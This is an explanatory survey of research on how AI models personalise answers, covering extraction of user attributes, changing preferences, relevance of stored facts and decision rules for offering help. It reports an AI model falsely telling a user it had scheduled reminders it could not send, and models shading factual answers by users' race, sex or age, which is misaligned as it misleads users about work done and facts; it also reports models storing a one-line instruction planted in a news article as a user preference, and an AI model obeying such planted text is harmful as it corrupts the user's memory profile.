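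### One statement can be enough

If a user writes "I'm allergic to nuts", the noise variance is close to zero, so that one statement gets a weight close to 1 and the population average gets almost none. Hearing it again would add almost nothing. The same goes for a user's job or the make of their camera, as long as the statement is about the user and still true.

A preference in a user's own words is weaker evidence than a stated fact but stronger evidence than a click. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues compared a language model with conventional recommenders at predicting what people would choose on Amazon and Goodreads. The recommenders learned from records of who had chosen what. The language model read each user's past reviews and the descriptions of the items, with no training for the task, and did about as well as recommenders trained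 on around a million interactions. Those interactions came from all users together, so the result does not mean that one review is worth a million of a person's own clicks. But their explanation for it applies to individuals too. A click records a single choice, while in a review people mention characteristics that many items share. Someone who says they gave up on a novel because of its slow start has given evidence about thousands of other novels. An assistant should therefore treat such a remark as less noisy than a purchase and let it move the estimate further.

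### What a model makes of real chats

The formula also assumes that each observation is about the user. Zhang and colleagues tested this for extraction, the step that turns conversations into user attributes. They ran the same extractor on chats from 47 real ChatGPT users and 30 synthetic users from three benchmark datasets. Three paid annotators rated each of the 1,983 resulting attributes against its source conversation as "makes sense", "maybe" or "doesn't make sense".

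Annotators judged an additional 22% of attributes problematic when the chats were real. Tests on synthetic users, which are common in this field, therefore make extracting attributes look easier than it is. The researchers' blog post, *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (Language Interaction Lab), adds that the main kinds of error barely exist in synthetic data. This seems too strong, since 357 of the 1,225 attributes that annotators doubted or rejected came from synthetic chats.

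Those 1,225 are 62% of the total, a large share, though it probably includes many attributes that only one of the three annotators doubted. The annotators agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They judged whether the chat supported each attribute, and only the user could say whether it was true. The extractor, Llama-3.3-70B, dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

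GPT-5.4 sorted the doubtful attributes by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | 53.9% | One translation request becomes "is learning French" |
| Missing evidence | 20.3% | The visible excerpt does not support the attribute |
| Task content mistaken for facts about the user | 16.1% | A fictional cover letter becomes "has five years of marketing experience" |
| Attribute only describes the current task | 6.0% | |
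| Other | 3.7% | |

An extractor overgeneralises when it records a lasting trait from a single request, such as "is learning French" from one request for a translation. This is a failure to shrink, because it treats the evidence from that request as if its weight were 1. More evidence helps here, because a user who isn't learning French will probably not keep asking for translations.

More evidence does not help when the assistant mistakes the subject of a task for a fact about the user. If a novelist writes sixteen scenes about a surgeon, the assistant gets sixteen observations that all suggest a medical career. The formula would give them a weight of 0.8 because it assumes that errors are independent and cancel out, but these errors share a source, so they accumulate. Zhang and colleagues address part of this problem by discounting correlated evidence when they merge overlapping attributes.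 However, sixteen scenes from one novel are no evidence about the novelist's job, so even a discounted weight would be too high.

Mistaken evidence about a user can also come from text the user didn't write. In an experiment in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), models summarised a local news article that contained a one-line instruction to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the instruction as the user's preference every time.

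Checking attributes before storing them removes many of these errors. Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the annotators' judgements to flag unsupported attributes. It caught 93% of the problematic ones, while GPT-5.4, given the same instructions as the annotators, caught 48%. About four in ten of RoBERTa's flags were false alarms. The researchers accepted this because flagged attributes go back to the extractor for revision, where sound ones can still be kept, whereas a bad attribute that is missed enters the user model.

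In a small trial on 250 attributes, this check-and-revise step raised the share that people accepted from 58% to above 90%. The trial shows that the assistant can avoid storing most false claims, but not how much useful knowledge is left afterwards. An extractor could satisfy every annotator by replacing "is learning French" with "once asked for a French translation", which is true but will hardly ever improve an answer.

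### Preferences that change

An attribute that was correct when the assistant stored it can be wrong a year later. Basic shrinkage gives old and new observations equal weight, so it reacts slowly to change. If the user whose sixteen requests averaged 7 makes the next one at 3, the estimate falls only from 6.6 to 6.4. That is reasonable if the request was a whim, but too small a drop if the user has changed.

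One correction is to multiply the weight by the correlation between people's preferences then and now. If that correlation is 0.5, sixteen old requests have a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.8, which is less than the weight of three fresh requests. The correlation depends on the attribute, since a native language hardly ever changes but an interest in pushchairs may last two years.

Gradual discounting is still too slow when an event changes a preference at once. If a user who has always wanted marathon training plans mentions a broken leg, the assistant should infer that they no longer want those plans, even though they haven't said so. ChatGPT's memory can use the date to change "You're going to Singapore" to "You went to Singapore", but the broken leg requires the assistant to work out which stored preferences it affects.

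A late-2026 study used 27,720 items to test whether nine models could tell when a user's preference had changed. According to Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, the models were almost perfect when users stated the change outright. When an event only implied it, the models were right between 2.2% and 13.3% of the time, while people were right 93.3% of the time. The models did worse than random guessing would have, so they were sticking to the old preference rather than just confused.

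Barlark reports that accuracy rose by 52 percentage points when the researchers presented the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, so the lowest scores may exaggerate how often assistants fail in daily use. With the conversational framing, however, models began to override preferences that users had stated explicitly. Neither losing track of a long conversation nor a lack of time to think explained the failure. Some models correctly worked out in their reasoning what the event meant for the user but were no more likely to act on it.

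When an assistant has reason to doubt an old preference, it can ask about it or offer options that suit either case, as well as act on it or drop it. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who says she prefers savoury food, mentions in a later chat some bakeries she has been trying, and after that says she now likes sweet things too. The researchers showed people 500 such dialogues in five languages and asked which reply they preferred. When the preference was settled, 90% of choices went to a reply that simply acted on it. When it was in doubt, as after the remark about bakeries, only 8.5% did. The rest were mostly split about equally between asking for more information, checking whether the preference still held, and offering options that suited either case. When newer evidence had replaced the preference, the share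 for simply acting on it fell to 6.2%.

In conversations with simulated users, eight models acted mainly on the stored preference in 83% of replies when it was settled, 59% when it was in doubt and 52% when newer evidence had replaced it. GPT-5.4 did best, taking a suitable approach in 62% of cases where the preference was in doubt and 68% of cases where it had been replaced.

In doubtful cases, the models chose a suitable reply 82% of the time when given four ready-made options, but only wrote a suitable one 37% of the time. When told which approach to take, they followed it on 95% of turns. Giving them an accurate history of the user's preferences did not close the gap, so a better memory alone would not solve the problem. Training that rewarded the approaches people had chosen in each situation helped more. With unfamiliar kinds of users, the drop in acceptable replies was a third smaller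 than after ordinary fine-tuning.

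## Which facts about a user bear on which questions

Even an accurate, up-to-date user model consists mostly of facts that are irrelevant to the question. An assistant can find the relevant ones with a counterfactual test, asking whether the best answer would be different if a given fact were false. In the dinner-plan example, the best answer depends on the user's nut allergy but not on their birdwatching.

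In symbols, an attribute *x* is relevant to a question when

argmaxₐ E[*v*(*a*) | *x* is true] ≠ argmaxₐ E[*v*(*a*) | *x* is false].

Here argmax means the answer with the highest expected value, and everything else the assistant knows about the user stays fixed. The test uses the best answer because what a model writes may change whenever its input does.

A relevant attribute does not always produce a gain. In the Git example, "is a beginner" passes the test, since a user who was not a beginner should get the bare command. But the best single answer is already the step-by-step explanation, so storing the attribute helps beginners only if some other clue, such as a job at a software company, would have led the assistant to guess wrong. Zhang and colleagues used a slightly different rule when they studied relevance, telling people to mark an attribute as irrelevant only if the response would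 be the same without it. By that rule, "is a beginner" is irrelevant here, because an assistant that lacked it would send the same explanation.

### Relevance, truth and similarity of topic

A stored detail about a user may be relevant to a question but false. Suppose an assistant stored "has kidney disease" after helping a user write a letter about a parent's dialysis. If the user later asks which painkiller to take, the assistant should check whether the user has kidney disease, because the answer depends on it. If the assistant had also wrongly stored "is learning French", it wouldn't need to correct that before answering, because it doesn't affect the choice of painkiller.

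A fact about a user can also be true and on topic but still irrelevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. A search for related memories will probably find that preference, but fast tracks would be a bad recommendation.

The opposite mistake is to overlook a fact because it came up in a conversation about something else. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,936 requests whose best answers depend on such facts. One is "Remind me of the formula for entropy." A physicist probably wants *S* = *k* ln *W* and a computer scientist *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, but the user's field may be apparent only from old chats about compilers and data mining. Other requests depend on the user's age, location, religion or health.

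Assistants often search a user's history by similarity. They turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fetch the texts whose numbers are closest to those of the request. Okite and colleagues tested such searches on histories of 200 conversations. One search placed a conversation that revealed the needed fact among its top ten results for 34% of requests. For the 895 requests that depended on age, location, or religion and culture, it did so less than 1% of the time, and the best of five systems did so only 8% of the time. They chose revealing conversations that were unlike the request and distracting ones that resembled it, so their figures show how similarity search can fail but don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use.

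Four recent models improved only a little when they read everything the user had written in a shorter history. Their answers fitted the user 43% to 47% of the time without any history and 49% to 57% with it. When the researchers stated the relevant attribute directly, the rate rose to about 95%, so the models could use the attribute but struggled to find it in the history.

### How people and models judge relevance

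In those tests, the supplied attribute was always relevant. Models do much worse when they have to decide whether an attribute is relevant. Zhang and colleagues matched 41 requests with attributes of the 47 ChatGPT users from their extraction test, which gave 3,969 pairs. Three people and five language models then judged whether each attribute should affect the answer. Each person marked about 20% of the pairs as relevant, and the models marked between 40% and 60%. The share is probably below 20% in everyday use, because the researchers had already dropped combinations of user and request for which a model identified fewer than two possibly relevant attributes.

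The models agreed with one another more than the people did, with an average kappa of 0.60 against 0.43. Agreement between models and people was lower still, at 0.30. Taking a vote among several models would therefore not help much, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

The researchers then compared ways of selecting attributes against the majority view of the three people. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of selected attributes that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant attributes that are selected). A perfect score is 1. Keyword search scored 0.24 and embedding search 0.38. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.515, the highest of the language models not trained for this task. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, improved from 0.417 to 0.641 after training on people's judgements.

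The small model improved by selecting fewer attributes. Its precision rose from 27% to 61%, but its recall fell from 94% to 67%, so it missed a third of the relevant attributes, while Claude missed 16%. F1 doesn't account for how harmful each mistake is. Missing a nut allergy is much worse than mentioning a hobby for no reason, so an assistant might do better to select more attributes when health is at stake.

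People's judgements are an imperfect standard too. The annotators were not the users themselves and were not recruited for specialist knowledge. An annotator who doesn't know that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys may mark kidney disease as irrelevant to a question about back pain.

Relevance also comes in degrees. RPEval, a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, labels each stored preference by whether the assistant should ignore it, let it support the answer alongside general suggestions, or let it dominate the answer. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to help generate everyday requests, and then preferences to match each label. They checked more than a thousand examples by hand and kept 953 as a test set. They told the models to consider whether each preference applied. The table shows how often people and models chose the right label.

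| | Ignore | Support | Dominate | All correct when there are several preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 6% |

All four models were far worse than people at ignoring a preference. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at it, but Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, had the lowest score on single preferences. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and all are more than a year old.

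The proposed remedy is to consider what the user would have typed. Someone who wanted fast, rhythmic tracks at bedtime would probably have said so, because the wish is unusual. A plain request for sleep audio therefore suggests that the user's normal taste doesn't apply. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an intention *i*, given the request *q* and the stored memories *m*, is proportional to

P(*q* | *i*, *m*) × P(*i* | *m*).

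The method has a language model rank the possible intentions by how likely the user would be to phrase each one this way, and separately by how likely each one was to begin with. It then picks the intention with the best combined rank. When there were several preferences, it handled all of them correctly in 24% of cases, compared with 7% for the best of the simpler prompts.

This reasoning suits preferences, because users generally know what they like, but it is dangerous for facts whose importance the user may not recognise. For example, someone with kidney disease may ask for a painkiller without mentioning the disease because they don't realise it matters.

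### What irrelevant facts do to an answer

An assistant wouldn't need to select attributes if it could safely give the model all of them and tell it to ignore the irrelevant ones. Askour and Merimi (2026), in *When More Data Is Not Enough*, tested this approach with facts about a shop's situation rather than its customers. Two invented customers asked for help renovating a bedroom to make it feel more spacious, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, recommended 25 products from the catalogue of a large home-furnishing retailer in Saudi Arabia.

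The researchers tested all 32 combinations of five facts that they could add to the model's input. They ran each combination five times per customer, for a total of 320 runs. They instructed the model to judge whether each fact was relevant and not to force irrelevant ones into its recommendations. Each list's score, between 0 and 1, was the average of three measures: whether the products suited the request, whether they reflected the relevant facts, and whether they obeyed the shop's rules.

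| Fact added | Relevant to the request? | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor's bedroom promotion | Yes | +0.029 |
| A trend for mirrors on TikTok | Yes, but the request already suggests mirrors | +0.012 |
| A sofa supplier's bankruptcy | No | −0.007 |
| A problem with candles in summer | No | −0.029 |
| Surplus wallpaper | No | −0.060 |

The model largely ignored the bankruptcy. It sometimes searched for candles but almost never recommended them. It recommended wallpaper, although the shop's rules excluded it.

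Askour and Merimi call the best score attainable with *k* facts the context-sufficiency frontier:

*F*(*k*) = max *A*(*S*) over all sets *S* of *k* facts,

where *A*(*S*) is the score when the model receives the set *S*. The right number of facts is the smallest *k* at which *F* reaches its peak. For one customer, the score was 0.84 with no facts, 0.94 with the best smaller set and 0.88 with all five. For the other, the figures were 0.81, 0.92 and 0.76, so supplying everything was worse than supplying nothing.

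Relevant facts improve the scores partly by design, because one measure counts the products that reflect them. The researchers also decided which facts were relevant only after looking at 43 of the runs. The evidence that extra, irrelevant facts do harm is more convincing, because the model broke a rule with them that it otherwise followed. Still, all the evidence comes from a single request and most of it from one small model, although 50 cases rerun with GPT-6 Astra showed effects in the same direction.

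The experiment also showed that adding a fact changed the list of products no more than rerunning the same input did, so a changed answer is poor evidence that a fact is relevant. If user attributes behave like the shop's facts, an assistant should select which ones to use before the model writes its answer, and a developer should check whether each one improves the result.

### What may change and what should not

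A relevant user attribute may change an answer's content, recommendation, level of explanation, tone or warnings, but it should not change the facts. The table applies this rule to three hard cases.

| Question | Attribute | What stays the same | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" | Has kidney disease | How ibuprofen affects the kidneys | The recommendation and the warnings |
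| "What is the difference between a mode and a scale?" | Is an artist | The definitions | At most, the choice of examples |
| "Has violent crime fallen in the past ten years?" | Strongly supports one party | The figures and how reliable they are | Which terms need explaining |

Whether someone can take ibuprofen depends partly on who is asking, so the answer can change from "yes" to "not without asking your doctor" without breaking the rule. The underlying facts are the same for everyone. Ibuprofen can reduce blood flow to the kidneys, which is rarely a problem for a healthy adult who takes it for a few days but can be serious for someone with kidney disease. A branching answer would tell every reader about both cases, while a personalised answer starts with the one that applies, so two users can get different advice without the answers contradicting each other.

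In Zhang and colleagues' example, a creative user who asks about modes and scales needs the same definitions as anyone else. Being an artist would matter if the term were ambiguous. A painter who asks what "value" means probably wants to know about the lightness or darkness of a colour, while an accountant probably doesn't. An assistant can give them different definitions that are both correct. Even then the gain may be small, because a generic answer can give both meanings in two sentences.

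Whether crime has fallen does not depend on how the user votes, so political affiliation fails the counterfactual test for that question. It would pass if the user wanted a speech for a party meeting, because then the party is part of the task. Questions of value are harder, because someone who asks whether to prioritise the economy or climate action might want advice that starts from their own values, or might want to hear the best case for each side. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT tailored its responses to political views it had inferred.

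Models also adjust answers to factual questions. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took real conversations from 1,396 people and added a question to the end of each. The questions covered medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries, and the right answers did not depend on the person's identity, which a doctor had confirmed for the medical questions. In some subject areas, Llama 3 and Qwen3 responded differently to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. Their answers on political facts leaned conservative for older users and liberal for younger ones.

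These results probably overstate how often users would notice a difference, because the researchers picked medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain and counted any statistically significant difference, however small. The direction of the results is still worrying, because accuracy is only one reason to give everyone the same facts. People who disagree about a policy also need common facts to argue from, and a user who receives a tailored version can't easily tell.

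A sceptic can reply that even if the facts are the same for everyone, the assistant still chooses which ones to mention, so users may form different impressions. Suppose raising the minimum wage would increase pay for 900,000 workers and eliminate 50,000 jobs (the numbers are invented). An assistant could tell left-wing users only about the pay and right-wing users only about the jobs. Every sentence would be true, but the two groups would form opposite impressions of the policy. Turning off personalisation would not entirely solve this problem, because a generic answer also leaves out facts.

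The reply is correct, but some selections are still better than others. An assistant should select facts based on the decision the user faces, not the user's opinions. The kidney patient needs to hear more about kidneys because they face a different choice. Left-wing and right-wing users who want to judge the same policy need both numbers. An employer planning next year's hiring has a reason to hear more about the costs, whatever their politics.

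*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one way to enforce this, which is to settle the content of an answer before personalising it. The system finds statements of identity in a request, such as "As a senior...", and checks whether removing them would change the information needed. It deletes those that make no difference and answers the remaining request. It can then adjust the tone and level of explanation, but it returns the neutral answer if the adjustment changes the meaning.

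This method reduced the variation in answer quality across 18 identities by an average of 77% before any such adjustment. It keeps constant both the facts and the choice of which ones to include. However, it can delete only the identities that users state, and the models that Kearney and colleagues tested reacted to earlier conversations in which users may not have stated theirs.

### Advice that is safe for one person and harmful to another

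The case for changing an answer a great deal is strongest for advice on health, money and relationships. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, tested six models on 14,000 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user whose profile describes an anxious 23-year-old asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. The models' answers averaged 2.79 out of 5 for safety when they were given only the question, and 4.00 when they were also given the user's circumstances, such as age, health, finances and emotional state.

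Part of this increase comes from the scoring, because one of the three criteria was how well the answer fitted the user's circumstances, which a model can hardly satisfy without knowing them. An assistant can get much of the benefit without a memory. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues let the assistant ask questions before answering, and an average of 2.7 questions raised the score from 2.86 to 3.77.

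Models seldom ask such questions on their own. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 5,181 scenarios that paired a question with a photograph and hid the user's profile. For example, a user might ask about a dessert that contains nuts without mentioning an allergy. The models answered directly 86% to 99% of the time, and without the profile none scored above 2.6 out of 5 in any of the 12 subject areas. They scored much higher with the profile, so they could give safer advice but rarely recognised that they lacked the information for it.

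Tailoring an answer helps most when the user has the most to lose. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used a model to judge health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without information about the user, the judge rated the advice 5 out of 7, or "safe". Given the information that the user was highly vulnerable, with several compounding problems such as debt, isolation and chronic illness, it rated the same advice 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with few such problems, the rating stayed the same or rose slightly.

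That drop of two points shows how much users differ. To measure how much a different answer would help, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question and collected new answers. The rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, so tailoring recovered about half of the loss. The exact numbers are uncertain because the researchers did not check the judge's ratings against human experts' ratings.

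Knowing more about the user does not always make an answer safer. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) found that models failed to meet user-specific safety standards even when they had the user's profile. Personal context can also lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate, according to *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026).

Clinicians' ratings suggest that health records make answers more helpful but not necessarily safer. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 3.0 Flash's answers when it was given no record, a summary of the user's demographics, conditions and medications, or full clinical notes averaging more than 10,000 words. Clinicians who could see the whole record rated the answers to 95 questions on a scale from −1 to 1. Average helpfulness rose from 0.13 without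 a record to 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with the full notes. Ratings of safety and accuracy did not differ significantly, partly because the generic answers already scored well.

One question was about what a fast heart rate means. The generic answer explained the possible causes. The user's record showed that her fast heart rate was persistent and that she also had weight loss and chronic fatigue, so the personalised answer could explain that these symptoms might be connected.

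The summary was as helpful as the full notes because it contained most of what mattered. The notes also gave the model more chances to confuse past and present, for instance by treating a discontinued drug as current. An automated check found such errors in 5.7% of answers based on the full notes and 2.8% of those based on the summary.

A model can still give too much weight to a relevant record. When one user asked how to treat skin redness, the model suggested only causes linked to conditions in the summary. Clinicians flagged the answer as potentially harmful because it left out other causes and did not tell the user to see a doctor. In RPEval's terms, the record should have supported the answer but instead dominated it.

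## Rating the expected benefit before answering

A relevant fact about a user can still make an answer worse, as it did for the patient with skin redness. An assistant therefore needs an estimate of the expected benefit before it uses what it knows about the user. The expected benefit is the gain from personalisation, as judged before the user sees an answer.

### When a guess is good enough to act on

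*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a rule for such decisions for LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then filled in an appointment, asked the user first, or did nothing.

Leave asking aside for now. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants help. Let *G* be how much better it is to act than to do nothing if they want help, and *L* how much worse it is if they don't. Acting is better on average when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

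*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

The threshold depends on the situation. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so *L* rises and the assistant should be surer before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, missing a chance to help does more harm, so *G* rises and the threshold falls. LookOut also let users set these values themselves.

Horvitz recommended that a system do less when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. Similarly, an assistant that is unsure whether a user is a physicist can choose one example from physics instead of building the whole answer around physics.

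### How Gumbo rates its own suggestions

The rule needs a value for every possible action, and these values were hard to supply for anything broader than a task like scheduling. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) had a language model supply them. Their assistant, Gumbo, watches the user's screen and offers help without being asked. It infers attributes of the user from screenshots and gives each a confidence score, such as "is likely going to a friend's wedding in Chicago" (0.8), "doesn't own any suitable formal wear" (0.6) and "needs to budget" (0.5). For each new attribute, Gumbo looks up related ones and has the model write five suggestions, such as searching for cheap suit rentals in Chicago.

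The model also estimates the probability *P* that the user would find any value in the suggestion. A further prompt asks for four ratings from 1 to 10. One is how long the suggestion will stay useful, and the other three go into the decision rule:

- the benefit *B*, or how helpful the suggestion would be
- the false-positive cost *C*ₚ, or how disruptive it would be if the user didn't want it
- the false-negative cost *C*ₙ, or how much it would matter if the user needed help and didn't get it.

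Showing the suggestion has an expected value of *PB* − (1 − *P*)*C*ₚ, and staying silent has an expected value of −*PC*ₙ. Gumbo shows the suggestion if the first is larger. Collecting the terms in *P* gives

*P* > *C*ₚ / (*B* + *C*ₚ + *C*ₙ).

This is Horvitz's rule with *G* = *B* + *C*ₙ and *L* = *C*ₚ. If the model rates the benefit *B* at 8, the false-positive cost *C*ₚ at 4 and the false-negative cost *C*ₙ at 2, the threshold is 4/14, or about 0.29.

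At a probability of 0.3, showing this suggestion has an expected value of 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 4 = −0.4, and staying silent has one of −0.6, so Gumbo would interrupt despite the negative value. That makes sense if silence does harm beyond the lost benefit, for example when the user is about to miss a deadline. But if the model's false-negative rating only reflects the lost benefit, the rule counts the same loss twice. Without that rating, the threshold would be 4/12, or 0.33, and Gumbo would stay silent.

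The rule is also lenient. If the model gives all three quantities the same rating, Gumbo shows any suggestion with more than a one-in-three chance of being useful. Even the most cautious possible ratings (1, 10 and 1) raise the threshold only to 0.83.

Shaikh and colleagues found that too many suggestions still got through. They attributed this to applying the rule to each suggestion separately, even though the burden of one more depends on how many others the user is seeing. They added a limit of one suggestion a minute, which still allows sixty an hour.

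Alternatively, the false-positive cost can rise with each recent interruption. If it doubled from 4 to 8 in the example, the threshold would rise from 0.29 to 0.44. *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home where recommending things too often can lower an assistant's score. At regular intervals, the assistant decides whether to make a recommendation. A simulated user then scores that decision out of 4, with one point each for content, frequency, timing, and communication and safety. One book recommendation suited a user who was enjoying an espresso, but it scored 3 because the assistant had been making too many recommendations. An assistant that learned from these scores improved from an average of 2.2 to 3.3 across 32 simulated people. Real users may be less consistent about how often they want to hear from an assistant.

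Shaikh and colleagues tried Gumbo on five people for five days. It only observed on the first day, then made suggestions on the remaining four days. Participants rated 25% of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, meaning strong or excellent, and two of the five wanted to keep the system. Another 21% of suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. For instance, it told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, although it could not send any.

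The participants were acquaintances of the researchers or of people they knew, which may have made them generous. No one used a version of Gumbo without the ratings, so the trial can't show how much the ratings improved the selection. The failures suggest correcting the rule so that the system multiplies the benefit by the chance that the suggestion will work, since the user gets the benefit only if it does.

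### Better than silence, or better than a generic answer

Gumbo's benefit rating compares a suggestion with no suggestion. That is reasonable for an assistant that speaks without being asked, but it can hide how little the user model adds to the content. One participant had moved to Gmail and never worked out how to turn on notifications. Gumbo detected this and wrote a step-by-step guide, which delighted them. Any chatbot could have written the same guide on request, so the gain came from detecting the problem. Another participant received a plan for moving house that took account of their roommate, budget and moving date. A generic assistant could not have written that plan even if it had known the user was moving.

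Gumbo's prompt instructs the model to consider how generic a suggestion is when rating its benefit, but not to compare it with what an assistant without the user model would have offered. Similarly, Horvitz's first principle was that automation should add real value over what users can achieve directly.

When a user asks a question, the alternative to a personalised answer is a generic answer rather than silence. The penalty for a false negative no longer applies, because the user still gets help. Suppose a personalised answer is worth 8 if the assistant is right about the user and −4 if it is wrong, while a generic answer is worth 6. Compared with the generic answer, personalising gains 2 points if the assistant is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. Personalising is therefore the better choice only when the probability of being right is above 10/12, or about 0.83.

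| What the user gets otherwise | Gain if right about the user (*G*) | Loss if wrong (*L*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, with a cost of 2 if they needed help | 10 | 4 | 0.29 |
| A weak generic answer, worth 3 | 5 | 7 | 0.58 |
| A good generic answer, worth 6 | 2 | 10 | 0.83 |

An assistant that used Gumbo's threshold to decide whether to personalise its answers would therefore personalise far too often. In the Git example, the bare command gains 3 points for an experienced programmer and loses 4 for a beginner, so the same rule gives the threshold of 4/7. The threshold is lower when a wrong guess does little damage, as when a misjudged example takes up one sentence of an otherwise good answer.

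*PRISM* (2026) offers another way to allow for what users could manage without help. It estimates separately whether the user needs help and whether they would accept it, since people often accept help that they don't need. If a false alarm costs *F* and a missed chance to help costs *M*, the system should step in when

P(accept) > *F* / (*F* + P(need) × *M*).

With *F* = 4 and *M* = 10, the threshold is 0.29 for someone who certainly needs help. If they have only a 20% chance of needing it, the threshold rises to 0.67. A good generic answer also raises the threshold, because it leaves less for a personalised answer to add.

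A system can also make the comparison without numbers. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model whether leaving out a stored fact would make the response worse. A fact does not stay just because it is on the same topic. This is close to the counterfactual test for relevance, but the prompt counts a response as worse if it is "generic or one-size-fits-all where a tailored response is possible". Because a tailored response is nearly always possible, this wording assumes the benefit that the prompt is supposed to check. The prompt also tells the model to keep a fact in close cases, which suits a first filter as long as a later step can still discard the fact.

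### Training against a generic answer

A model can also learn when personal knowledge helps without stating a rating. In *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context in Personalized Question Answering*, Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani (2026) trained models to decide whether to search a user's past questions and what to search for. In one example, the user asks how many papers a postdoc should expect to publish. The model searches for the user's field and institution, finds earlier questions about jobs for mathematicians, and answers that one or two papers a year is common in mathematics.

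The training is a form of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes five answers and can search freely while doing so. A model judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it covers what that user wanted to know. In the standard method, an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

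The researchers added a comparison with a generic answer, written without any search by a frozen copy of the original model. If *rᵢ* is the score of answer *i*, *r*₀ the score of the generic answer, and μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, then

advantage of answer *i* = (*rᵢ* − *r*₀ − μ) / σ.

The model was meant to search only when searching would improve on the generic answer. The table shows average scores on LaMP-QA, a set of questions about art, lifestyle and society.

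| Model | No personalisation | Trained without the generic comparison | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.336 | 0.439 | 0.481 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.474 | 0.526 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.375 | 0.446 | 0.495 |

Adding the comparison raised the scores of all three models by about 0.05, which took them from roughly matching the best rival method to beating it by 9% to 12%. The larger difference from the first column is harder to interpret, because the trained models had also practised writing answers that the judge scored highly, and the unpersonalised ones apparently had not.

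However, the formula doesn't explain the improvement. Suppose three answers score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the generic answer scores 0.3. All three are better than the generic answer, but they all get negative advantages because the formula subtracts both the generic score and the group's average. The formula also subtracts the same amount from every answer to a question, whether or not the model searched. In the basic theory of this kind of training, that doesn't change what the model learns on average. The improvement may come from details of the training that the formula leaves out, or from chance differences between training runs.

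A model can learn when to search even without the extra term if some of its answers to a question use a search and others don't, because training then makes the better answers more common. In this experiment, the models searched about once per question early in training and more often later. Searching more often is reasonable for LaMP-QA, which scores answers against each user's own account of what they wanted. To learn when not to search the profile, a model would also need to train on many questions for which the profile is useless.

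### Predicting which answer the user will prefer

The judge in that experiment was a language model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead trained a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, on users' judgments. Developers use such predictions to train assistants. In the study, 87 people built memory profiles from their own ChatGPT accounts and compared pairs of answers to their own past questions. One answer in each pair drew on nine retrieved memories, and the other used none.

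The reward model compares the two answers on twelve features, *x*₁ to *x*₁₂, and estimates the probability that the user will prefer the one with memory:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₂*x*₁₂.

The researchers fitted the weights to 291 pairs for which people had a strong preference, and tested the model on people left out of the fitting. It predicted 72.8% of choices correctly. Always picking the answer without memory would have been right 55.0% of the time, and GPT-5.2 acting as a judge was right 58.1%. Perfect accuracy is impossible because people are inconsistent. When some participants repeated their comparisons three days later, they chose the same side in 74% of cases where their preference had been strong.

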